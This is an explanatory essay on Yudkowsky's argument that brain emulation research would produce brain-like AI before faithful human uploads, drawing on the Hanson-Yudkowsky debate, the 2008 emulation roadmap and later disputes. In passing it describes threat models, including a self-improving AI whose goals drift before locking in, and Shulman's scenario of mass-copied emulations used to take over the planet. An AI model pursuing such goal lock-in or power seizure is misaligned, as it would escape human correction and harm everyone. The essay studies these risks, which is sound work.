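# Yudkowsky's argument that brain research would produce brain-like AI before brain emulations

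## Brain emulation, brain-like AI and the 2008 debate

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technology for copying a human brain into software. Engineers would record the structure of a particular person's brain in great detail, turn the recording into a program, and run it on a computer. The program should then think and behave as that person would. Such a copy is called an emulation, an upload or an "em", and nobody has made one of a human or a mouse.

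Some people who worry about advanced AI have hoped that brain emulation would arrive first, because an emulation would have the values of the person it copied. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, known until 2013 as the Singularity Institute), has argued since 2008 that emulation research would probably produce brain-like AI first. Well before an emulation worked, he thinks, scientists would know enough about how brains operate to build an AI on the same principles but without human values. If he is right, funding emulation research as a safety measure could make dangerous AI arrive sooner.

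### Three routes to human-level machine intelligence

The argument depends on how much someone must know about the brain to build a thinking machine, which varies greatly with the kind of machine.

An emulation needs an enormous number of facts about a single brain. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, distinguish emulation from simulation. A simulation reproduces what a system does, while an emulation also reproduces the internal causes of that behavior. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, illustrate the difference with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model may imitate the diarist's style and opinions very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it will most likely make one up. An emulation would either find the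 memory or report that there was none.

Neuromorphic AI, or brain-like AI, is software that uses principles from the brain without copying a particular person. (Engineers also use "neuromorphic" for computer chips that imitate neural tissue.) Developers of brain-like AI need to understand how the brain does something useful, such as learning from experience, well enough to write a program that does it the same way. They don't need to know how one person's neurons are connected. As an example, Sandberg and Bostrom suggest that someone might simulate the microcircuits of the cortex and their learning rules efficiently enough to use them as a general learning system. That system would learn as a brain does, but it wouldn't have any particular person's memories.

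De novo AI starts from engineering and mathematics, and in principle needs no neuroscience. Yudkowsky used the phrase in a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, which MIRI published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). In one of his posts there, he compares the problem to flight. Someone who understands the concept of lift can build a flying machine that isn't much like a bird, while someone who knows only that birds somehow fly will struggle to build one. Today's large language models are mostly de novo AI. They reproduce some human behaviour but, according to the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, they do not process information with the brain's architecture. The distinction between de novo and brain-like AI is not sharp, since artificial neural networks began as drastically simplified neurons.

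### What it takes to copy a brain

Sandberg and Bostrom wrote their roadmap after a workshop in Oxford in May 2007, which Hanson attended along with specialists in brain scanning, computing and neuroscience. They list three capabilities that an emulation project must have: scanning, "translation" and simulation. Translation covers processing the images and modelling the neurons, which means working out how each kind of cell and connection behaves so that a scan can run as a program.

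Scanning would very likely destroy the brain. A laboratory would fix the dead tissue chemically, cut it into thin slices and image each one. The thinnest nerve fibres can be 50 nanometres across or less, and the workshop's consensus was that a scan would need a resolution of 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres. In 2008 electron microscopy looked like the only method that could resolve individual connections, but it reveals little about the tissue's chemistry. Software would then trace the images into a connectome, a map of the connections between the neurons.

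A connectome alone is not enough to emulate a brain. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists had mapped its whole nervous system by 1986. More than twenty years later, Sandberg and Bostrom noted, science still lacked detailed measurements of the neurons' electrical behaviour. They leave open how much of a neuron's behaviour researchers can deduce from an image of it. Inferring function from structure remains unsolved, according to Zanichelli and colleagues, who count recording activity in living brains as a separate core capability because wiring alone does not reveal how strongly or how often neurons fire.

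The computing power an emulation needs depends on how finely it has to copy the brain. The roadmap sets out eleven levels of detail, from a high-level description of information processing to a simulation of quantum interactions between molecules. In an informal poll, most of the workshop's participants expected that something between level 4 (networks of neurons that fire in spikes) and level 6 (the same, plus electrical detail within cells and concentrations of chemicals) would be detailed enough. A project that works at a coarse level needs less computation but has to know what brain areas compute, which is very hard to find out. Working at a finer level takes a vast amount of computation, but the project can rely on simpler and better-known rules. All this assumes what the roadmap calls scale separation, meaning that below some level the details stop mattering to the brain's larger behaviour.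 Sandberg and Bostrom concede that emulation may be infeasible if no such level exists.

They also thought it mattered which capability matured last. If computers were the bottleneck, emulations of larger and larger animals would appear one after another, and society would see human emulation coming. If the bottleneck was scanning resolution, image interpretation or neuron modelling, powerful computers would already exist when that problem was solved, and emulation could jump from simple animals to humans with little warning.

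The claim in the roadmap most relevant to Yudkowsky's argument is that a brain can be copied without much understanding of the whole. Sandberg and Bostrom say that a project needs a database of the brain's low-level parts and the local rules by which those parts change from one moment to the next. Knowing how a piece of cortex is organised and how it responds to signals is logically separate from knowing why it is organised that way. Their example is coherent oscillations, rhythms that might help the brain bind concepts together. If these rhythms arise from the properties of neurons, a correct simulation of the neurons will produce them, even if the experimenters have never thought about rhythms. They write that it is quite possible for scientists to learn every component and interaction and still have no insight into how these add up to intelligence.

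They qualify this a page later, saying that some functional understanding is unavoidable because researchers need theories to tell which data are relevant and need to know something about high-level brain function to test whether a simulation is working. How much understanding researchers need in practice is disputed, and separate evidence bears on that question.

Sandberg and Bostrom also mention, among the reasons to pursue emulation, that partial results could be useful in pattern recognition and AI. They add that a high-level understanding of the brain, if anyone reached it, could probably be used to make artificial intelligence. Their 2008 roadmap therefore already described spillover, the part of emulation research that also helps people build brain-like AI, and treated it as a benefit.

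### Why a copied person seemed safer

Anyone who builds an AI from scratch has to give it human values, and nobody has a reliable way to do that. An emulation seems to avoid the problem, because the values come with the brain. Zanichelli and colleagues mention a similar hope among the motives for the field, that AI whose architecture mirrors the human one might be easier to align with human values. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts that a finished emulation would be "aligned or mostly-aligned AGI, in a sense" (AGI is artificial general intelligence), and that an emulated person who could think fast and improve their own mind might be able to prevent a disaster with other AI.

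The other attraction of emulations is familiarity, since people have long experience of human ambition, boredom and resentment and could expect to recognise them in a copy. Yudkowsky accepted this. In the 2008 debate he put emulations in the "modified-human family", though partly as a warning, since modified humans might slowly go insane or come to resent being exploited. Hanson's reasons for relative calm had more to do with economics. He expected emulations to leave humans alone mainly because killing humans would threaten the institutions that kept the peace among emulations. He also thought that other AIs would have less of a hardware advantage over emulations than over biological humans, and that an AI modelled on the architecture of emulations would match human values more reliably. This last view is nearly the opposite of Yudkowsky's worry about brain-like AI, although Hanson was picturing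 a world in which emulations already existed.

The safety case for emulations is weaker than it first looks. Human values have not stopped humans from seizing power, and an emulation can be copied. Carl Shulman, who wrote guest posts for the debate, described a government that scans a few loyal experts, runs huge numbers of copies at high speed and takes over the planet. The case also requires the emulation to be faithful. If engineers fill gaps in their knowledge of the brain with machine learning, as the Effective Altruism Forum essay points out, they add something that did not come from a human, and each addition weakens the reason for trusting the result. Still, an emulation at least starts from a particular person, unlike the alternatives.

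Yudkowsky thought the usual alternative was very bad. He expected researchers with shallow insight, who could get an AI to work without knowing quite why, to build one that improved itself haphazardly. Its goals would drift as it did so, until it became capable enough to lock in whatever goals it had ended up with. He wanted Friendly AI, an AI whose goals are reliably good for humanity and stay so through every round of self-improvement, and he believed that only deep understanding could produce it.

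### Hanson's "Emulations Go Foom"

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated these matters in November and December 2008 on Overcoming Bias, the blog they shared. They mainly discussed whether a generally intelligent AI could improve its own abilities very quickly, which they called going "foom". Yudkowsky thought a single AI might outgrow the rest of the world this way. Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, expected gains to spread among many competitors, as they had in earlier economic revolutions. They held a live debate on the same themes in 2011, according to LessWrong, the site that grew out of Yudkowsky's writing for the blog.

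On 22 November 2008 Hanson posted "Emulations Go Foom", in which he tried to test the question on emulations, the kind of AI he said he understood best. He called them "bots" and cited Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap, which had just come out.

An emulation that costs more to run than any human's wage is of little direct use, but exclusive rights to one that costs less than most wages would be worth many trillions of dollars. Hanson doubted that anyone could raise a trillion dollars for a project with a 1% chance of success, even if society would gain from the gamble. Once the price of that 1% chance fell below a billion dollars, he expected dozens of groups to try. If the prize is ten trillion dollars, a 1% chance of it is worth a hundred billion, which is a hundred times a billion-dollar stake.

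Each project would first aim for as much fidelity as it could afford, to get an emulation people could talk to. Most would run out of money within a decade, and others would learn from their failures what not to try. Eventually one project would produce an emulation that was clearly sane and cooperative. Hanson could not imagine many different ways to emulate a brain, so he doubted the winner would be much more than a year ahead.

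Engineers would then race to make emulation cheaper, trying many shortcuts and checking each time that the emulation stayed sane. Hanson expected costs to fall quite easily by several factors of ten before further savings became hard to find. A few large gains would come from key insights, and most of the rest from many small improvements. When the cost fell far enough below the wages of some profession, someone would start selling emulations of its members. Emulations would come to dominate the economy, which would settle into much faster growth. Some firms and nations would get very rich, but enough information would leak between rivals that Hanson could not see any one of them taking over the world, unless there were a strong world government or a powerful cartel.

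He gave no calculation for the several orders of magnitude. When challenged in the comments, he explained that he was measuring from a first emulation that would probably contain far more detail than it needed, and said he thought the roadmap supported this. It partly does. Sandberg and Bostrom say that early emulations may need finer detail than later ones, because nobody will yet know what can safely be left out. Two of the workshop's participants thought that the first emulations might need detail down to protein complexes, while mature ones could mostly model spiking neurons and their electrical properties. Yudkowsky objected to the idea that anyone could find such savings without understanding the brain's software well enough to write an AI of their own.

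Hanson wrote in the same comments that the scenario "assumes whole-brain emulation without other forms of machine intelligence", and that he would leave its chances against other scenarios to other posts. He wrote this post to ask how much anyone would need to worry about friendliness if emulations came alone. *[SEQ RERUN] Emulations Go Foom*, from a community series that revisited the debate, summarises the post as Hanson's view of the most likely route to an intelligence takeoff, which overstates what he claimed there. Hanson later based a book, *The Age of Em* (2016), on the premise of working emulations. The reviewer at Econlib (2016) was willing to grant the technology but criticised the social reasoning.

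Specialists differed sharply on whether emulation would come first. Nick Bostrom and Vincent Müller asked several groups which research approaches might contribute most to human-level machine intelligence, and let them choose more than one. According to *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, 46% of participants at conferences on artificial general intelligence picked whole brain emulation, while none of the hundred most-cited authors in AI did.

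In Hanson's scenario, dozens of well-funded teams work on the brain for years, most fail, and the survivors learn from the failures. Because he assumes that no other machine intelligence exists, he doesn't have to consider what a team with an unfinished emulation, investors to repay and a good working knowledge of how the cortex learns might build instead.

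## The argument step by step

The argument now attributed to Yudkowsky, that emulation research would produce brain-like AI before it produced an emulation, comes mostly from other people's restatements. In his exchanges with Hanson between about 2007 and 2011, Yudkowsky discussed copying the brain, understanding it, and which would come first, but he did not explicitly make this more specific claim.

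### From the mailing list to Jane Street

The earliest statement of the argument is a message to Hanson on a mailing list for researchers in artificial general intelligence, probably from late 2007. Hanson had explained that he started from a rough estimate of how long whole brain emulation would take, and wanted to compare other routes to AI with that. Yudkowsky replied by asking whether anyone had ever *first* reproduced a useful effect by copying biology at a low level, without knowing how the low level produced the effect. He would not have been surprised by one example, but he would have been by three, or by a single major one.

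Yudkowsky pointed out that cars do not reproduce the biochemistry of horses, nor does sonar reproduce that of bats. Engineers first understood the effect they wanted, then designed backward from it. He thought people made an exception for the brain because they could easily imagine copying one cell by cell but found it hard to imagine anyone understanding intelligence. In his view, this only showed how little they knew at the time. He suspected that the idea of an emulation that left intelligence as mysterious as ever was a way to keep the future from sounding absurd, since forecasters could then predict thinking machines without also predicting that somebody would work out what thinking is.

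He predicted the order in which brain-like AI and brain emulations would arrive, but not the dates. He wrote that nobody in 1880 could have known whether powered flight would come before 1900, but that someone might validly have guessed that machines unlike birds would fly before machines that copied a bird's muscles, tendons and wingbeats.

This argument from precedent works better against emulating brains to get intelligence than against emulating them to reproduce a particular person. An engineer can state briefly what a car is for, but nobody can write down a person's memories and character and design a machine from that description, so reproducing the person requires copying. Someone who only wants intelligence is in much the same position as the builders of cars and aeroplanes. The precedents also favour machines that are nothing like animals, so they support de novo AI at least as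 much as brain-like AI.

Yudkowsky next objected in November 2008, in a comment on *Emulations Go Foom*. He doubted that anyone could make a working emulation vastly cheaper without knowing enough to write an AI from scratch. Claiming that someone could make an emulated bird far more efficient without understanding how it worked, he wrote, went much further than suggesting that someone could emulate a whole bird. He added that a technology that could cut the cost of uploads a thousandfold without driving them insane could also upgrade them.

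Here Yudkowsky ties efficiency to understanding, and much of the later argument rests on that link. But he was describing what happens after the first emulation runs. In the same thread, Carl Shulman described how huge numbers of fast emulated researchers could experiment on working emulations, find out precisely how human minds operate, and use the results to program an AI by hand. Brain-like AI would come before emulation only if researchers needed that understanding earlier. They might be unable to build a model with every detail in it and have to decide what to leave out. Hanson answered that the first emulation would probably carry far more detail than it needed, which would leave the simplifying until after the first success, as in his earlier account.

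Two weeks later, on 7 December 2008, Yudkowsky published "Artificial Mysterious Intelligence", a post against trying to build AI without understanding intelligence. He listed five such plans, including waiting for intelligence to emerge from the Internet, loading a computer with common-sense facts, and duplicating the brain part by part from scans. He conceded that duplicating the brain would work, given enough time and resources, and that rerunning evolution would too, though it might take a computer the size of the Moon. But he objected that the hope of copying a brain without understanding it gave people an excuse not to work on the real problem, and that builders who did not know how their AI worked would have no grounds to expect anything good from it.

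Hanson commented that some systems are just a mass of details, and that anyone counting on future insights should ask how many the field needs and how often they occur. Yudkowsky replied only that the existence of compact insights is a separate question from whether people will find them in reasonable time.

In a live debate with Hanson at the trading firm Jane Street in 2011, Yudkowsky guessed that the field needed about ten more insights the size of Judea Pearl's work on causality: "Definitely not one. Not a thousand. Probably not a hundred either." He based the guess on how much researchers already understood and how much they did not, as far as he could tell from an encyclopedia of cognitive science. He also argued that the brain's basic design cannot be very complicated, because the genome has to specify the whole body as well as the brain. By his figures, the human genome has about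 thirty thousand genes and holds about 750 megabytes, at least 90% of it junk.

Yudkowsky admitted that this was more an intuition than a calculation. The genome may limit the size of the brain's design, but it doesn't show how hard that design is to discover. He himself called it a shock that something so simple could be so hard to understand.

### The five premises

In the restated version, the argument runs roughly like this:

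1. An emulation needs working models of neurons and of the circuits they form.
2. Researchers who build and debug those models will find out how the brain learns.
3. That knowledge is enough to make a capable AI, and it arrives before anyone has a faithful copy of a person.
4. Somebody will use it to make one.
5. The AI they make will lack human values.

If all five hold, AI without human values comes before emulation, and work on emulation helps it along.

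Yudkowsky and Hanson agreed that emulation requires neuron models, and Yudkowsky did not argue for this. When Hanson said at the Jane Street debate that the "modeler" might be the last piece to be ready, Yudkowsky, who had just said that Hanson had studied the subject in more detail, asked what he meant.

The claim that the work will teach researchers how the brain learns is a reconstruction. Yudkowsky came closest to stating it on the mailing list, where he wrote that natural phenomena have stopped being mysterious by the time engineers duplicate them. He meant this as a general lesson of history and did not describe how a laboratory debugging a model of the cortex would discover its learning rules. Later writers have addressed the question directly. *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering* distinguishes uploading with and without reverse-engineering the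 brain, and is pessimistic about the latter.

The claim that such knowledge is enough to build a capable AI draws more on Yudkowsky's own statements. He implied in 2008 that anyone who could slim down an emulation could write an AI. The claim that the knowledge would come before any faithful copy of a brain is again a reconstruction. One commenter found it intuitively probable that dangerous brain-like AI would precede uploads, but admitted to having no strong technical argument for it.

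Hanson disputed the more basic claim that a good learning method gets a machine very far. The day before "Artificial Mysterious Intelligence" appeared, he had written that it was "pure fantasy" to expect human-level intelligence from raw data and the right mathematical architecture. Yudkowsky asked whether a human baby wasn't an example of that. Hanson replied that babies inherit a great deal of information about which patterns to look for, and that adults then direct their attention and tell them things. At Jane Street he compared a mind to New York. He said a planner could lay out a better city in the desert, but few people would move there, because New York's power comes from all the particular things in it.

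Yudkowsky pointed out that chimpanzees have almost the same brain areas as humans, though some of these areas are smaller in chimpanzees. They also know things that humans don't, such as how to fish for ants with a branch, yet this knowledge doesn't make them better than humans at any science. He concluded that a fairly small change in brain architecture had let humans produce knowledge far faster than evolution could. Hanson instead credited language and culture, which let people accumulate what others had learned.

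If a mind's power comes mostly from its method of learning, a team that extracts that method from the brain has the valuable part. But if it comes mostly from what the mind has already learned, the team has only a system that hasn't learned anything yet, and an emulation is worth much more because it includes that knowledge. Hanson said at Jane Street that he thought emulation was the most likely way to get the content of human heads into computers.

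The claim that somebody will build the AI needs little defence, since it takes only one team, which need not be the one that did the neuroscience. In 2011 Yudkowsky imagined a small group that combined a few new insights of its own with the published insights of the wider scientific community, then went "down into their basement" to build an AI. He told the audience, to laughter, that the Singularity Institute planned to keep its own most important insights private and hoped everybody else would publish.

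Yudkowsky had long held the general view that an AI will not be good for humanity unless its makers know how to make it so. Applying this view to brain-like AI takes a further step, because such a machine would have something human in it. Someone in the Institute's circle addressed this by commenting that an AI inspired by the brain would have had no human upbringing and would lack high-fidelity human emotions. Builders who want a machine that works need the part of the brain that learns. Finding and copying whatever makes people kind or loyal is extra work, and a team in a hurry could leave it out. The team might also choose to include it, so the premise that a brain-like AI would lack these traits also depends on what its builders want and how much time they have.

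### A wrong number

For brain-like AI to arrive before emulations, partial knowledge of the brain has to be useful even though a partial emulation is not. At the Jane Street debate, Hanson said that an emulation is useless to its makers until it works, but once it works, it is as capable as a person and they can make many copies. He compared it to a signal from aliens, which is noise until somebody decodes it. Yudkowsky restated this as a curve with a step in it. A laboratory that had spent one extra year on its technology might suddenly be able to absorb everything in a human head while its rivals still had nothing.

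Yudkowsky then said that dialling 90% of his phone number correctly does not get the caller 90% of Eliezer Yudkowsky. This analogy can help explain why emulation projects might spend decades without a working product. Meanwhile, the same projects would accumulate facts about learning, memory and attention that an AI developer could use one at a time. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that solving nearly everything about emulation would be great, but solving anywhere between 5% and 95% of it would be quite bad. These percentages are illustrative, and nobody has measured where the dangerous range starts.

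Yudkowsky himself used the phone number image to make a different point about chimpanzees, that 90% of a human is neither a human nor 90% of a scientist. Taken that way, the image can be used against the argument as well as for it. If general intelligence also has a sharp threshold, someone who has worked out 90% of how the brain learns may have a program that does nothing remarkable.

The argument survives this if brain-like AI has the lower threshold, and there is a decent reason to think it does. Developers of brain-like AI can use any combination of parts that produces a working learner. If they don't know how the brain stores memories, for example, they can use an ordinary computer's memory. An emulation team has less freedom because it must reproduce a particular person's mind, and each part it replaces with its own invention may take away something of that person. This difference doesn't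 establish how many years would separate the two achievements. Some people in the later discussions thought the gap was small, and that a scan good enough to produce something brain-like and functional would be nearly good enough to produce the person.

### Arrival dates

The example below uses invented dates, not forecasts, to help show which premises the argument depends on. Suppose that an emulation needs scanning, neuron modelling and fast enough hardware, so it arrives when the last of these three is ready. Suppose also that brain-like AI needs hardware and an understanding of how the brain learns, so it arrives when the later of these two is ready.

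| Invented case | Scanning | Neuron modelling | Understanding | Hardware | Emulation arrives | Brain-like AI arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modelling is slow | 2050 | 2060 | 2045 | 2040 | 2060 | 2045 |
| Modelling needs no understanding | 2044 | 2042 | 2045 | 2040 | 2044 | 2045 |
| Modelling needs no understanding, but scanning is slow | 2050 | 2042 | 2045 | 2040 | 2050 | 2045 |

When modelling is slow, brain-like AI arrives fifteen years before emulations. This is the case Yudkowsky's argument describes, where researchers learn the brain's methods before their model is good enough to copy someone. Hanson also thought it more disruptive for modelling to finish last, but because an emulation could then arrive by surprise. Nobody could say when the modelling would be done, whereas if scanning came last, he expected a big consortium to form and pay for the final scan. In Yudkowsky's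 argument, the trouble comes earlier, during the fifteen years before the first emulation.

Emulation would come first if neuron modelling were finished in 2042 without revealing how the brain learns, scanning followed in 2044, and researchers understood the brain's learning methods only in 2045. The strict form of the premise that modelling reveals those methods rules this case out, because modelling could not then be finished before the methods were understood. Someone who believes that a brain can be copied without understanding how it works will think the case quite possible.

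If scanning is delayed until 2050 and everything else stays the same, brain-like AI again comes first, even though copying a brain still requires no understanding of it. The understanding needed for brain-like AI could come from ordinary neuroscience, with no contribution from the emulation projects. Yudkowsky could therefore be right that brain-like AI would come before emulation but wrong about the cause, because emulation research might not have brought it any closer.

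If the hardware needed for brain-like AI and for emulations becomes available at the same time, brain-like AI comes first whenever scanning or modelling is finished only after both the necessary understanding and the hardware are in place. If the hardware comes last, the two arrive together, unless one can run on less hardware than the other. Brain-like AI probably could, since it can leave out biological detail that doesn't contribute to learning.

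The table also assumes that a team can build an AI as soon as it understands how. If building it takes ten years from 2045, brain-like AI arrives in 2055. That is still before emulation if modelling is slow, but five years after it if only scanning is slow. For brain-like AI to come first, the knowledge has to precede emulation by more than the time it takes to build the AI.

### Two different forecasts

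In 2011, Yudkowsky mainly expected de novo AI, built from those ten or so insights. When an audience member at Jane Street asked about a team making an artificial human brain in a basement, he said this was not what the Institute had in mind. He called the brain "a completely crap design" and cited the Wason selection task, a logic puzzle in which most people choose the wrong cards to turn over to check a simple rule. He thought that building a machine that worked like a brain would miss the point of building a better intelligence. He hoped to make an AI so unlike a human that comparing their speeds would make no sense.

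This does not contradict the argument about brain-like AI, because he was describing what he would build, and the argument is about what other people would build if emulation research made it possible. But if de novo AI arrives in 2035, every date in the table is too late to matter. If de novo AI instead requires thousands of missing insights, as Hanson's view of the mind suggests, it could be very far off, and the brain might be the only place to find a design that works.

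They also overlap. Yudkowsky said in the same debate that an AI with "the basic insights that underlie human intelligence" would have enormous advantages once its designers added what computers do well, such as running faster than neurons and rewriting their own code. Some of his ten insights might therefore come from neuroscience. A laboratory working on emulation could discover one by chance and publish it, and a de novo project could use that idea without copying anything else about the brain.

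## Does copying a brain require understanding it?

Yudkowsky's argument fails if engineers can finish modelling neurons without finding out how the brain learns, and Hanson thinks they can. In *Brains Simpler Than Brain Cells?*, he argues that developers of ordinary AI need a substitute for nearly everything useful that a whole brain does, while an emulation team needs substitutes only for brain cells. Those substitutes only have to do what the cells do for the brain, which is to take in signals, change their internal state and send signals out. Much of a cell's complexity serves other purposes, such as reproduction, and a model can leave it out.

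### Modelling cells instead of minds

Hanson draws part of his evidence from the areas of the brain that first process sight and sound, which researchers can already imitate. He writes that the cells there seem to do quite simple things for the brain, as most cells in other organs seem to do for the body. A whole mind looks harder to him because people do such a wide range of tasks. Even if a simple system could do each task, one that did all of them might have to be complicated. He takes "intelligence" to mean little more than being better at mental things, and sees no reason to expect a simple principle behind it.

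If cells are simple, the rest of the project also gets easier, since a scan can record less detail and the emulation can run on a smaller computer. Hanson noticed that people were much more excited about progress in AI than about progress in modelling neurons, as if they expected to find a substitute for the brain before a substitute for its cells. He did not rule this out, but it would mean that intelligence can be far simpler than evolution's version, and that evolution's version depends on complicated cells that no model can simplify.

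He gave an analogy in Scientific American's *When Simulations Replace Reality*. Someone who wants to move a program from an old computer to a new one can watch what it does and write a new program that does the same. Or they can write an emulator, which makes the new computer behave like the old one, and run the program without learning how it works. Timothy B. Lee objected in *Reply to Hanson on Brain Emulation* that computers are easy to emulate because engineers design them to be easy to reason about. Brains didn't evolve to be easy to reason about, so they probably have some features that a computer can't simulate efficiently. The analogy also assumes that whoever writes the emulator knows exactly how the old computer behaves, and nobody yet knows exactly how neurons behave.

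### Knowing what to measure

Randal Koene, a neuroscientist who proposed the term "whole brain emulation" in 2000, took part in the workshop behind the 2008 roadmap but did not think the result was a roadmap. In MIRI's *Randal A. Koene on Whole Brain Emulation* (2014), he complained that the roadmap dealt almost entirely with collecting structural data and did not address system identification, which means working out what a piece of tissue does from its input and output signals. He also suggested that in biology a good model of something increasingly counts as understanding it. By that standard, nobody could copy a brain without understanding it. But that understanding might consist of thousands of fitted equations, which would not be much use to an AI developer.

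Koene went further on a podcast, Brain Inspired's *BI 103 Randal Koene and Ken Hayworth* (2021). He said he might once have emphasised that a team that knew the underlying mechanisms and scanned enough tissue would end up with a working brain. He now called this "a bit naïve", because it assumes that the team has collected the right data, converted it correctly into the model's parameters and chosen the right model, all of which needs testing. To check that a model works like a human hippocampus, a region important for memory, researchers need to know fairly well how a human hippocampus works. They need this knowledge before they can ask whether they have copied a particular person's hippocampus. Koene thought they could do this without understanding everything about that person, but they would have to understand a great deal about human brains in general.

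Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, cites Koene to support Yudkowsky's prediction that brain-like AI would come before brain emulations. Byrnes thinks that work on emulation would necessarily reveal how the brain learns (*Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective*, 2023).

Byrnes collected evidence for this in *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering*. One example is a group of cells in the hypothalamus that release the hormone oxytocin in synchronised pulses during suckling, which makes milk flow. A programmer who wants only the effect can write a rule that releases a pulse every few minutes. Researchers needed decades to derive the pulses from the properties of the cells, although the cells were unusually easy to reach and the researchers knew exactly what they were trying to explain. In their 2008 model, the cells release chemicals from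 their dendrites, the branches that textbooks describe as a neuron's inputs.

In another example, an animal gets sick a few hours after eating something new and then avoids that food. Cells in its cortex keep a chemical trace of the taste for up to eight hours. An experimenter who assumed that a neuron's behaviour depends only on the last few seconds would collect data that made no sense. Byrnes also points out that many receptors set off chains of reactions that can change almost anything about a cell, including which genes it uses and how its connections change with learning. A team whose simulation doesn't match the data needs some idea of what the circuit is for to tell which of these it has left out and whether the omission matters.

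These examples are good evidence that copying a brain is hard, but weaker evidence that the effort would teach anyone how to build AI. The work on oxytocin cells explained how milk is released, and an emulation team could spend years on similar problems without finding out much about how brains learn. Koene's hippocampus example supports Byrnes's conclusion better, because someone who could recognise a correctly working hippocampus would know a lot about how brains store memories.

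Byrnes argues separately that the brain's learning methods are far simpler than the brain. Like Yudkowsky, he reasons from the size of the genome, inferring from its roughly 20,000 protein-coding genes that the brain's algorithms consist of at most a few thousand functional components, and perhaps only hundreds. Hanson's approach would be favoured if there were far fewer kinds of cell than kinds of circuit, but Byrnes suspects that the numbers are about equal because the low-level parts are so varied. The thalamus, for instance, contains a junction where three neurons meet instead of two, and one of them is wired backwards.

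He has also argued that learning the main principles of human intelligence would be easier than understanding everything a microscopic worm's nervous system does. To explain how people learn languages or write programs, researchers can ignore anything that doesn't contribute to those abilities. To explain the worm fully, they would have to decide whether each quirk helps it survive, such as a molecule that slightly changes how it twitches and so perhaps how visible it is to predators. This supports the idea that building brain-like AI requires less knowledge than making a faithful copy, though that knowledge need not come from an emulation project.

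### The dispute over davidad's plan

In 2023 a researcher known as davidad proposed a plan that might produce human uploads before 2040 if given unlimited funding. He defended it that November in *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, a dialogue whose other participants included Anders Sandberg, who co-wrote the 2008 roadmap, and Lisa Thiergart of MIRI.

Davidad reasoned that because people react quickly, individual neurons must respond even faster, too fast for chemicals to diffuse much further than the tiny gap between one neuron and the next. Everything else involved in fast thinking must therefore be electrical, and in brain tissue voltage differences exist only across membranes. If this is right, a scan can ignore most of what is in a cell, including its DNA, and record only membranes and synapses (the junctions between neurons).

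But the outlines of the membranes would probably not be enough. Proteins in the membranes control how a neuron responds, and davidad thought that much of memory is stored in the density of these proteins at each synapse. He was about 70% confident that the need to measure them would be an obstacle, and about 30% confident that glia, the brain's other main type of cell, would be one.

He estimated that scanning a human brain and spinal cord in ten years would require about $120 billion worth of microscopes. The tissue takes up about 1,400 cubic centimetres, and his method swells it elevenfold in each direction to make fine detail visible, which gives about 1.9 cubic metres. A light-sheet microscope covers roughly 10⁻¹⁴ cubic metres per second, so the scan would take 1.9 × 10¹⁴ seconds of microscope time. Finishing in ten years would require about 600,000 microscopes at $200,000 each. X-rays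 from particle accelerators could reduce the cost to perhaps $3 billion, but they reveal much less about which proteins are where.

To solve the problem of testing, he proposed using organoids, small clumps of lab-grown human neural tissue. Researchers would record an organoid's activity, then slice and scan it, and check whether a simulation built from the scan produced the same activity. Machine learning would help find the rules that connect structure to activity. This is a good reply to Koene, since comparing two sets of signals does not require a theory of what the tissue is for. But an organoid has no behaviour to check. Thiergart added that small samples might leave out important processes that involve the whole brain. Another worry in the dialogue was that researchers would endlessly adjust parameters, and that a bad model might fit the data very well because it was so flexible.

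Readers pointed out that the argument from speed leaves out learning, which can take hours or days. Davidad agreed that uploads made by any process he knew of would probably be unable to learn or form memories. He added that Yudkowsky thought this made them useless for reducing existential risk. One commenter said that such a copy of the physicist Edward Witten would know far more string theory than GPT-4, but couldn't build new ideas on other new ideas, and so couldn't write the kind of papers Witten writes.

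I think this is the best evidence in the whole dispute for Yudkowsky's side.

Engineers may be able to copy the brain's fast electrical activity without knowing how the brain learns. But a copy that can do research has to learn, so they would need working rules for how experience changes the connections between neurons. A developer of brain-like AI wants much the same rules.

Some people would avoid the problem by copying behaviour instead of cells. In a reply to Byrnes, a commenter proposed filling a laboratory with cameras and sensors, recording everything a mouse sees and does, and training an artificial network to act like that mouse. Another network would then learn to predict the first one's settings from brain scans. The dialogue's participants discussed a similar idea, training a large model to predict human brain activity. Thiergart worried that the result might match the recordings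 but still behave unpredictably in new situations. Byrnes has objected that recordings can't capture a childhood memory that the person never recalled during recording. Copying behaviour needs the least neuroscience, but it gives up much of the reason for trusting an emulation.

### What worms and flies have shown

Forty years after biologists mapped the nervous system of *C. elegans*, nobody has a satisfactory emulation of the worm. Researchers have built basic models that include all its neurons, but these do not reproduce everything it does. Max Schons, who led the project behind the 2025 report on the state of the field, writes in *Building Brains on a Computer* that the main difficulty is getting the data to set each neuron's parameters, and that computers from the 1980s could have run a simple model of the worm. The best recordings capture about half of the worm's neurons when it is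 held still, and less than a third when it can crawl, because its head swings too quickly to follow.

The failure to emulate the worm C. elegans may be weaker evidence about emulating human brains than the worm's small size suggests. Koene told MIRI that the worm's neurons do not fire in spikes, and that each does such a distinctive job that the 302 of them are more like 302 brain regions.

Simulations of fruit flies have gone better. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues published a model of a fly's brain with about 140,000 neurons. They took the wiring from a connectome and, as Mineault (2026) explains in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, gave every neuron the same electrical properties. They set the strength of each connection by multiplying its number of synapses by a single constant, which they adjusted by trial and error. When they stimulated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, activity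 spread through the network much as it does in a real fly. According to Schons, the model reproduced parts of feeding and grooming, but most of the virtual brain was silent and it couldn't fly, court or learn.

This is the best result so far for Hanson's view, since very crude cells with the right wiring produced recognisable behaviour. But Mineault notes that wiring determines much of what a fly's brain does and varies little from fly to fly, whereas what a mammal's cortex does depends much more on learning. So the result may not carry over to the human cortex, which an emulation most needs to get right. The model also had no learning method for AI developers to borrow.

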